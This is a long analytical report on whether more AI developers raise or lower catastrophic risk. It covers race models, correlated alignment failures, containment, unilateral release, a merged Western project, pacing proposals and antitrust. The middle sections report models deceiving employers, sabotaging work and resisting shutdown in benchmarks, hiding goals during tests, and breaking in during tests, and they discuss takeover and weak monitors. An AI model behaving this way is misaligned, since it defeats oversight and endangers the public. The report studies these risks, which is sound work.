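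In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for problems such as flattery and willingness to help with misuse, and both published the results in August. A rival has different tests and a reason to look hard for faults, so it may find things that a company's own staff missed. But the models were already public, so the results could not stop a release. In July 2026, according to Business Standard, Elon Musk suggested that competitors review each other's models before release. This would be more useful, but it would also show each company how far its rivals had got. In several of the race models, such knowledge can make companies less careful.

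A more recent case looks like a clear race to the top. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators almost the same access as employees. Altman then said that OpenAI would adopt the practice too, Business Standard reported. Amodei had made the burden easier for his main rival to accept, because both companies would bear it. How much this improves safety depends on what the evaluators may see and whether anyone has to act on what they find.

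The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades AI companies on their policies and practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and five other companies, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, received grades in the D range. None of the eight scored above a D for its plans to control AI that might threaten human survival.

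The gap between the top three and the rest suggests that good practice spreads slowly, if at all, beyond the companies that started it. The lowest grades show signs of improving, since two Chinese companies had received an F the previous July. But the panel relies heavily on what companies disclose, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more about what it already does.

### The missing figures

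There are no known audited figures tracking any AI developer's safety spending over time. Anthropic's own figure, mentioned earlier, covers a single week. Without comparable figures for other years and companies, nobody can check whether developers spend less on safety when a new rival appears.

AI companies' promises are a poor guide to what they do about safety. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported soon afterward, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to that amount.

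Even good figures on how much companies devote to safety would need careful interpretation. If a company's compute quadruples in a year while the share for safety halves, its safety researchers still have twice as much compute as before. Whether that makes the company more or less safe depends on how much more dangerous its models have become. Companies also draw the line between safety and capability work differently, and one under pressure to look responsible could classify all work that serves both purposes as safety work.

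Testing time would be easier to measure. Each developer could publish the dates when it finished training a model, when testers had access to the final version, and when it released the model. Outsiders could then see whether testing time shrinks when a rival is about to launch. The Financial Times report gives some information about these dates for one company, but not enough to separate the effect of competition from that of better tools.

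Isolating the effect of the number of developers would be harder still. The number of serious developers has grown since 2023, but the models' abilities, the money at stake, government attention and the evidence of danger have grown too. Any of these could have made companies more or less careful. Hill and Stein could compare thousands of proteins with different amounts of competition, but there is only one AI industry to study.

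### Can a careful newcomer make its rivals safer?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a competitor in 2021, so their defence of that decision is the main argument that an extra developer can improve safety. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company argued that powerful AI may arrive soon whatever one group of people decides. It also argued that much of the research needed to make AI safe requires access to the most capable models, which only a company near the frontier can afford to build. On this view, such a company can also show that safety and profit are compatible, and customers, recruits and regulators will then press its rivals to match it.

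Critics reply that the newcomer also speeds up the race. Anthropic itself ended GPT-4's lead of almost a year, and since then no company has had nearly as long to test a model without losing first place. A careful company has to keep up with less careful ones to stay influential, which gives it a reason to relax its rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026. People who leave to found a new company can also no longer argue for caution inside the old one. Jacob Coxon, a scientist who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control", according to Business Standard.

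Suppose that two equally matched companies would each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if they built advanced AI first. A more careful third company, whose chance would be 4%, then joins and has a one-in-three chance of building it first. If only the winner can cause a catastrophe and the two rivals are no more or less careful than before, the total risk falls from 10% to 8%. If the newcomer makes its rivals more reckless, it still lowers the total risk as long as each rival's figure stays below 13%.

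The result is different if every company that builds advanced AI can cause a catastrophe, whether or not it was first. If the same chances are independent, two companies create a total risk of 19%, and the careful newcomer raises it to about 22%. To offset the risk it adds, the newcomer has to persuade both rivals to cut their risk from 10% to about 8% each.

In a race with a single winner, a newcomer may help just by being more careful than average. If several companies end up running advanced AI, the newcomer has to change what the others do in order to help, and the measures that rivals are known to have copied so far, such as published safety frameworks, are among the easiest to adopt.

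## Are several developers' systems more or less likely to be aligned than one developer's?

An extra developer would change the risk from advanced AI even if competition made nobody less careful, because there would be one more system that might be misaligned. How much the risk changes depends on what one misaligned system can do when other developers' systems exist, and on whether different developers' systems fail for the same reasons.

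### Three answers from the same numbers

Suppose that five developers each build an advanced AI, and that each system has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned. The 10% is invented, and holding it fixed sets aside the effect of competition on effort. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10%, 41% or 0.001%, depending on how the systems affect each other:

- If only the first system matters, the other four make no difference and the risk is 10%.
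- If any misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, all five have to be aligned. The chance of that is $0.9^5$, or 59%, so the risk is 41%.
- If one aligned system can contain the rest, a catastrophe happens only if all five are misaligned. The chance of that is $0.1^5$, or 0.001%.

For only the first system to matter, it would have to take control or stop the other developers before they finished. Armstrong and colleagues' race model assumes something like this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some writers expect whoever builds superintelligence first to be able to take over the world. Even then, the risk is 10% only if the first developer is typical. If the five developers' risks were 2%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 20%, the average would still be 10%. But the least careful developer might finish first because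 it spent less time on safety, in which case the risk would be 20%.

A single misaligned system would be enough to cause a catastrophe if attacking is much easier than defending, or if the system can do permanent harm before anyone reacts. Rendall and colleagues warn that one actor's failure to align a superintelligence could be catastrophic. Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop dangerous ones, partly because people wouldn't trust them with the necessary power.

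The most hopeful case requires aligned systems to notice a misaligned one in time, be strong enough to stop it and have permission to act. Yann LeCun's idea that "good AI" will stop "bad AI" is a version of this case. The essay *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* doubts that such a defence would work but doesn't rule it out.

### Can aligned systems contain a misaligned one?

The essay's main argument is that a defender has to succeed in every domain. If an attacker can take over by winning in one, such as biological weapons or hacking, the defender's strength in the others doesn't help.

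Suppose that a misaligned system attacks in four domains, and that aligned systems would stop it 95% of the time in each. If the results are independent, they stop it in all four 81% of the time. With five developers, each with the same 10% chance of producing a misaligned system, the risk of catastrophe is then about 9%, slightly lower than the 10% risk from one developer whose system nobody can contain. If the aligned systems succeed only 90% of the time in each domain, the risk with five developers is 16%. Five developers are as safe as one if aligned systems contain about 79% of misaligned ones, so a small change in the quality of defence can determine whether five developers are safer than one.

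Defenders would also have to obey the law, while a misaligned AI could steal money, break into computers and copy itself onto them. The essay points out that a private security company's AI could do little outside its clients' systems, and that a police AI could act only in its own country and only after a crime. But defenders would have legal access to money and staff, and could ask the authorities for help.

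*Michael Thiessen's Shortform* adds that an AI guarding a house couldn't just wait for an attack, because the attack might begin by cutting off its power supply. It would have to monitor and control a large part of the outside world. If this is right, people could get effective protection only by giving the defending AI a great deal of power, which would be dangerous if they were wrong about its alignment.

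Containment would be harder still if misaligned systems worked together. Thiessen reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, often argues that competing AIs would coordinate with each other but not with people. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* argues that AIs could win without being much cleverer than humans, because they could come to outnumber us. If failures were independent, three or more of the five systems would be misaligned less than 1% of the time, but developers have too much in common for their failures to be fully independent.

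### Do different developers' systems fail together?

The leading developers share methods and training text, and researchers move between them, so the same hidden flaw could appear in all their systems at once.

In a simple model of this, all the systems share the same fate with probability $\rho$, because a method they have in common either works or fails. Otherwise, each succeeds or fails independently. Each system's own chance of misalignment is still $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two developers' results. With $n$ developers, the risk if any misaligned system is enough is

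$$\rho p + (1-\rho)\left[1-(1-p)^n\right]$$

If one aligned system can contain the rest, it is

$$\rho p + (1-\rho)\,p^n$$

The table gives the results for five developers when $p$ is 10%.

| Correlation | Risk if any misaligned system is enough | Risk if one aligned system can contain the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 6% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

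Even a slight correlation between failures removes most of the protection that containment seems to offer. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.1 makes a catastrophe a thousand times as likely, though still much less likely than with one developer. If a single misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the same change slightly lowers the risk, because when failures happen together there are more outcomes with no failure at all. People who trust containment should therefore want developers to use different alignment methods, while people who think a single failure would be fatal should want them all to use the same one, as long as it is no worse than the alternatives.

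Language models make similar mistakes about facts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points, so separate ownership may do little to make capable models' errors independent.

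Two other studies measured the correlation directly:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Earlier research puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, though not on the same questions.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 when different small models made rough numerical estimates. At that level, averaging 30 answers from different models is only as good as averaging 1.65 independent ones. By the same formula, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, five answers are worth about 1.5.

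These are errors of knowledge, and two models that get the same fact wrong may still have very different goals. Shared errors could still weaken containment. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct when it would have given the same answers. An AI that monitors another company's system might overlook a dangerous action for a similar reason.

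Tests of behaviour show larger differences between developers. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models simulated office jobs in 35 scenarios. While doing routine tasks, each model came across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and a chance to misbehave, such as by deceiving its employer or sabotaging its work. The table shows how often models from each developer misbehaved.

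| Developer | Models tested | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 55% and 62% |
| xAI | 1 | 36% |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 33% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 4% to 19% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 0.2% and 7% |

Models from the same developer had fairly similar rates, which suggests that a company's own training choices matter a lot. Zhang and colleagues also found that no two models had the same pattern of weaknesses. Both findings are evidence against a correlation close to 1. However, threats to a model's goals or continued operation tended to cause more misbehaviour than other threats, so the models may have some triggers in common. Models with different average rates may also still misbehave most in the same situations.

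*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios and found that a model that behaved well in one respect usually behaved well in others. Self-preservation was an exception. This makes it somewhat easier to choose a system to monitor the others, since the best model on one measure will probably be good on most.

Tests like these may miss the most dangerous kind of shared failure. Rendall and colleagues note that leading models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. If the usual training methods gave every system a goal that it hid during tests, all the developers could get good results even though all their systems were misaligned.

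*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends treating serious misalignment in one developer's model as evidence about every developer's models, because the theoretical causes, such as rewarding the wrong behaviour, aren't specific to one company's methods. The break-ins by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 support this. The correlation between different developers' alignment failures is therefore probably well above zero but below one, although nobody has measured it for misalignment itself.

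### Why the most optimistic developer decides

A developer can also decline to release a system that it considers too dangerous. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this safeguard weakens as more people can decide independently. If any of them can go ahead alone, whoever most overestimates the benefits determines what happens.

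In their model, each of $N$ people estimates the value $V$ of an action, such as releasing a system, and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average, but each has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the action is actually harmful, the chance that at least one person takes it is

$$1 - \Phi(-V)^N$$

Here $\Phi(-V)$ is the chance that one person correctly holds back. When $V$ is −1, a single developer releases the harmful system 16% of the time. With four developers, at least one releases it about 50% of the time, and with nine, 79% of the time.

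Everyone in this model wants what is best for the world, so removing the profit motive wouldn't solve the problem. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause a chain reaction and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, which led to Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, though Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge his decision.

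One remedy is for each person to demand stronger evidence before acting, just as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less than their estimate of an item's value. If the values of possible actions also follow a bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, four people do best by acting only when their estimate is above 1. This cuts the chance of the harmful release described above from 50% to 9%. A beneficial release with a value of 1 would still happen 94% of the time. But a company in a race may be unwilling to use the higher threshold if it expects its rivals not to.

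Developers could also learn from each other's decisions. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the problem is smaller if people treat others' inaction as evidence. A company that saw four rivals hold back similar systems would have good reason to reconsider. This works only if the company knows what its rivals have built and why they are waiting, and AI companies usually keep both secret.

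*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't clearly favour deferring to the group, as even Bostrom and colleagues concede. Someone who ignores a mistaken consensus can do a lot of good. The objection is weaker for irreversible decisions, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

If developers rely on the same safety tests, their estimates of risk will share some errors, and they are more likely to make the same decision about whether to release a system. Each extra developer then adds less to the chance of a harmful release than it would if they used different tests. But if the shared tests miss a danger, several developers are more likely to release harmful systems.

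The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent, because the person who most underestimates its value can block it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. A pause that required every developer's agreement would have the same weakness.

### When more developers help alignment research

Extra developers may lower each system's chance of misalignment by discovering better alignment methods, since every developer can use a method once it is published. Rendall and colleagues call this the "flipside" of the unilateralist's curse, because only one country needs to find a solution and share it. They cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

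Suppose that safe AI requires a new alignment method and that each of five developers has an independent 30% chance of finding it in time. All five have it 83% of the time if anyone who finds it publishes it, but only 0.2% of the time if they all keep their findings private. Sharing therefore matters most if a single misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe. Secrecy would do much less harm if one aligned system could contain the rest, because only one developer would need the method.

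The 83% also assumes that each new developer brings a full team of its own. If five developers instead divide the researchers who would have given one developer a 30% chance, each has only about a 7% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is still 30% if they don't repeat each other's work, but most of them won't have the discovery if whoever makes it keeps it secret. New developers help if they attract people who would otherwise have worked on something else, or if they fund approaches that existing companies have rejected.

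Countries and companies have different incentives to share alignment methods. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each should want the other to have good alignment methods. But they expect a race to increase secrecy and make joint research harder. A company may keep a method private if the method also makes its products more reliable, or if publishing it would reveal something about an unreleased model. Other developers may not adopt even a published method if it makes AI slower or more expensive to run.

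News of failures can be as useful as new methods. With more developers, one of them is more likely to discover a problem while it is still small enough to fix, and rivals can find more problems by testing each other's models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers explain why misalignment found in another company's model wouldn't appear in their own. But developers can learn from each other's failures only if companies disclose them, as OpenAI did when it published a technical report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

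### Many aligned systems with different owners

Solving alignment would not prevent a takeover that an AI's owner wants. Five aligned systems could still work for five owners with incompatible aims, and *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that some owners may want their AI to take over, either because they think it would govern better or because they fear that a rival's AI will take over first.

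Rendall and colleagues expect governments to want AI that serves their own interests. They also expect systems that don't seek power to lose influence to systems that do. They warn that an aligned system may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones. For example, its owner might remove restrictions that put it at a disadvantage.

Competition between AI systems could also increase the risk of war. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so two countries could each believe they would win. Or one might attack early because it feared the other was about to gain a permanent advantage. But Rendall and colleagues also describe ways AI could make peace easier, such as by helping to check compliance with arms agreements and letting countries make promises they couldn't later break.

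Another danger is that people gradually give up control to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how institutions could hand important decisions to AI, come to depend on it and eventually have no realistic way to take them back. No single disaster or misaligned system is necessary for this to happen. Having many developers makes the handover harder to resist, because a company that insists on human approval for every major decision may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't.

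Having several developers makes it easier to replace a system that performs badly, and Sienicki and Sienicki count the ability to replace AI as one of the things that keep people in control. But switching suppliers only replaces one AI with another, so it doesn't restore control to people if they can no longer do the work without AI.

The main advantage of several aligned systems is that they can limit any one owner's power. If one company or government tried to seize control with its AI, others could resist with systems of similar strength, whereas a single project would have no such rival. In a comment on *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Seth Herd doubts that this arrangement can last. He thinks the only workable long-term strategies are probably to stop AI this powerful from spreading or to have a benevolent takeover.

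His doubt is strongest if attack is easier than defence, because each additional owner could then do irreparable harm. If defence is easier, a balance of power could last as long as no owner gets far ahead. AI that speeds up its own development could quickly end that balance, even if every system remained aligned with its owner.

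## Would fewer developers, or a shared limit on speed, be better?

If competition makes AI developers hurry, governments could reduce the number of competitors or limit how fast they all may go. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggests that major governments could set up a project that many existing developers would join, or that everyone could agree to limit how much the most capable AI improves each year.

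In Gan's model, a single lab develops AI at the same pace as several labs under a shared speed limit, because it has no rival to beat and there are no other labs whose losses it could ignore. The choice between the two therefore depends on what the model leaves out: who would control the AI, how China would respond, and whether anyone could enforce a limit on separate companies.

### What a single Western project would change

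Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging the leading Western developers, in practice the American ones. It is a rough research note, updated in March 2025.

The clearest benefit of a merger is that American companies would stop racing each other. Forethought thinks this may matter less than it seems, because governments could also regulate separate companies, and teams within a merged project might still compete. Competition can raise safety standards as well as lower them. The alternative to a merger could therefore be a well-regulated industry rather than today's race.

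The effect on the race with China is less clear. By the earlier estimate, pooling the five American developers' chips would put a merged project about 11 months ahead of OpenAI. A longer lead over China would give the United States more room to slow down later, at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own developers in response. If its largest developer has a quarter of the country's AI chips, as assumed earlier, merging would quadruple that developer's compute. That equals about a year of growth if compute doubles every six months, so China would gain at least as much as the United States. The one-quarter share is hypothetical, but the example shows how a merger could leave the gap between the two countries unchanged.

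A merged project might also waste some of its advantage. Forethought expects it to have more bureaucracy and possibly fewer new ideas. Fusion research may be a warning, because most of the money went to one reactor design, the tokamak, and some people think better designs went unexplored as a result. Others reply that fusion needed stronger magnets and would have been slow anyway. China might also try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if the government had created the project to beat China, slowing down might be politically difficult even with a comfortable lead.

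Security should be easier with one project, which would have fewer systems to defend and more money and government help to defend them. However, it would also attract more determined thieves. Suppose that each of five companies has an independent 5% chance per year of having its best model stolen. The chance of at least one theft per year is then about 23%, so a single project would be safer if its own risk were lower than that. This comparison is somewhat too favorable to the single project, since thieves who robbed the weakest of the five companies might get a model well behind the best.

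Forethought concludes that a merger is more likely to keep dangerous models from criminals and small states than from China, which has the most resources and would have the strongest motive to steal them.

### Should we compare the same date or the same capability?

The worry that a merged project would attract more determined thieves partly depends on comparing it with separate companies on the same date. It would attract more serious attacks mainly because its AI would be more capable than theirs at that point. The companies' models would be just as tempting to steal once they reached that level, so it is fairer to compare the two at equal capability, even if they reach it on different dates.

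For example, a merged project might reach some dangerous level of capability in month 24, while separate companies might reach it in month 35. Thieves would have about the same motive in both cases. The separate companies would have had 11 more months to improve their security and alignment methods, but they would soon have several dangerous systems to protect instead of one.

The merged project could instead wait until month 35 and spend the extra time on safety, which is hard for a company to do when a rival is a few weeks behind. Comparing at equal capability therefore makes a merger look worse if its managers would go at full speed, and better if they would use some of the time gained for safety.

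### Who would control the single project?

Forethought leans against a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. Today, a company that built an AI secretly loyal to its chief executive would have to hide this from rivals with the skill to discover it and a reason to expose it. A merged project would have no such rivals at home. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. A president could also work much more closely with one project than with several, which would make the project and the government less independent of each other. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize power permanently.

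Careful design could reduce these dangers. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. But Forethought points out that such rules would be policies that powerful people could later change. Companies in a competitive market, by contrast, have to offer good products to survive.

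The risk that a small group uses AI to seize power deserves less weight the more likely people are to lose control of AI altogether, since nobody can use an AI to seize power if nobody controls it. Suppose that with several developers there is a 20% chance that AI escapes control and, if it doesn't, a 5% chance that a small group uses it to seize power. The combined risk is 24%. A merger that halved the chance of losing control would be worthwhile as long as it kept the second figure, the 5%, from rising above about 16%. If the merger reduced the chance of losing control only from 20% to 19%, that limit would be about 6%.

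Forethought's position is close to the second case. It expects a merger to do little to prevent AI takeover, because China would speed up and regulation could limit the harm from domestic racing anyway. Someone who thinks regulation will fail could accept everything Forethought says about power and still favour a merger. Forethought calls the overall effect very unclear and thinks improving the design of either arrangement is more useful than pushing for one of them.

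Sam Altman also opposes a single winner. In September 2026 he warned that one person or company might use powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported. His opposition is not surprising, since his company would lose its independence in a merger, but he describes the same danger.

### The case for a cautious public developer

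In the race models, companies hurry because they want a commercial prize and ignore much of the harm to others. A publicly owned developer would have no shareholders seeking that prize, and its owners would be the people at risk. It could accept a long delay, or pay for alignment research that no company expects to profit from.

A public developer that operated alongside the existing companies would control only its own speed. It would need enough chips to stay near the frontier, and getting them would either leave fewer for the companies or increase the total number in use. If it replaced the companies, it would have all the problems of a single project.

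Some designs fall in between. A public project could do only the pre-training and the main safety tests, and let several companies adapt and sell the resulting models. One organisation would then set the pace, while companies would still compete on products, though the public project would have each new model first. Alternatively, a coalition of countries could run several projects that trained similar models at the same time, so that no single project got ahead.

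Public ownership doesn't guarantee caution. Governments may care more about beating a foreign rival than companies care about beating each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two bitter rivals can be more dangerous than five milder ones. The project's caution would also depend on whom the government appointed to run it. President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. An American project founded in 2026 would therefore probably have put speed first.

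### How AI companies came to ask for a limit

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI development. The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. An analysis from Fudan University noted that the pause Anthropic described depended on verification and on well-funded developers in several countries stopping together, so it would need both the United States and China to take part.

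In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. They argued that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

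The signatories, who included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. The statement is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies feel unable to slow down alone, but weaker evidence that they would accept any particular limit.

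OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours, Fortune (2026) reported, and both paused some of their training that summer. OpenAI stopped one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. Anthropic announced in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Some people in the industry credited the statement for these pauses, according to Fortune, although the models' break-ins during tests had given both companies a more direct reason to pause.

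On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which the law firm Holland & Knight summarises in three steps:

- Each company would admit outside evaluators, as described earlier, much as large banks give office space to bank supervisors. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits. For example, a model that could break into computers at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer continued. They might also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI.
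- Democratic countries would then seek an agreement with other governments, including China's, with inspections to check compliance.

*‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that evening. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea. Altman later said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that OpenAI now prepares a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

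### Does auditing slow anyone down?

On 29 September, five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised safety controls and audits in four layers, but Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't address how fast they develop AI. In his model, the accord fails to slow the race because a lab that passes its audit gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Nvidia signed less than three weeks after Huang opposed a slowdown, which fits this reading.

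The accord's supporters could answer that there are other ways to reduce risk besides slowing down. Gan accepts that audits can improve safety work, and in his model, a large enough increase in safety research lowers the risk even though the labs keep racing. But that result came from making every lab give five times as much of its compute to safety, and the accord would need to require something comparable to have a similar effect.

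Supporters could also argue that audits change what companies know. The labs in Gan's model choose one level of research at the start and never learn anything new about the danger. Real companies do learn, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after seeing what their models had done. An auditor who found a serious problem earlier might cause an earlier pause. Finally, a government can't enforce a speed limit without inspectors, so it makes sense to train and place them first.

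These are good reasons to have audits, but an audit alone only shows how much risk a company is taking. The inspectors would also need some power over what the company does next. In the AI Futures Project example that Gan uses, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, so a company over the cap has to stop or improve its safeguards. The example assumes that this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

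### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed on 30 November

Amodei (2026) proposes a law with such powers in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but he wants developers to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely.

He also announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that no particular incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if progress was too slow. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers moved from capability work to safety and security, though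 smaller research projects continued.

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became too much smarter than people. So they proposed limiting how much smarter AI could be than people, and said the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They wanted many companies to succeed under common standards instead of a race with a single winner, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

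| | Amodei's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | A government agency, under a new law | Developers, by agreement |
| When they apply | At capability thresholds chosen by the agency | At capability thresholds based on perplexity and other tests |
| What a developer must show | Matching improvements in safety and security | Adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor the model |
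| Use of AI to build its successor | A wait of 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model | No specific rule |
| If a company breaks the rules | The government could block training or release | Not specified |

The waiting period is the most direct attempt to stop AI from rapidly improving itself. If every model had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be no more than about four to six generations a year, however quickly the models worked. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research. That would allow up to 26 generations a year, so for now it is more a test of the idea than a real limit. A law would also have to define "much more capable" carefully, or a developer could avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

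### Do these commitments bind anyone?

Each company can end its own pause whenever it likes, so the pauses don't bind the companies as a common rule would. Anthropic itself decides when its security is good enough to start pre-training, just as it chose in February to drop its earlier promise to pause. The accord is voluntary, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would check compliance.

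According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic's pause happened, because only the company knew the original date. The article also notes that in October, Anthropic's stock-market listing documents had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. This earlier disclosure makes the November announcement less of a sacrifice than it seemed, but makes the delay more believable, since a company can face legal penalties for false statements to investors.

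OpenAI said its September pause in training and testing its most capable models had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei says that holding back the Mythos model from February to June 2026 probably erased much of Anthropic's lead of several months. But the companies kept releasing new products throughout the autumn, as The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* noted, citing The Washington Post.

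Six weeks is a short delay compared with how much development has accelerated. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 92 weeks.

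In Gan's model, if one of three labs finished six weeks later and the others didn't respond, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74%. If all three finished six weeks later, it would fall to about 72%. These figures depend on an invented level of danger, but they illustrate why short pauses achieve little unless they are part of a much longer slowdown.

Past attempts at self-restraint have gone better among scientists than among companies. Homeland Security News Wire cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists did much to keep research on altered DNA from outpacing safety. It contrasts this with Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. AI companies are more like Boeing because they could lose investors and customers.

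### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

In the United States, companies that agreed to slow down might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight explains, courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or simply restrict output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harm to it.

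Courts may give safety little weight under either test. Holland & Knight cites a 1978 case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding as protecting the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence.

The firm thinks a court would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own development schedule, very differently from an agreement to slow down. The joint research agreement would be easier to defend, but it would not slow the race in Gan's model because it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

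*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reported that Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits on speed. Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption before earning the public's confidence. He is right about steps that a company can take alone, such as hiring auditors, but those don't protect it from a rival that continues at full speed. A law that limited every developer's speed would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement with each other. It would also cover companies that refused to cooperate.

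### Could anyone check?

A limit on capability needs a measure that all developers accept. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which is closely related to the loss in a scaling law. If $L$ is the average loss per token, measured in natural logarithms, then

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

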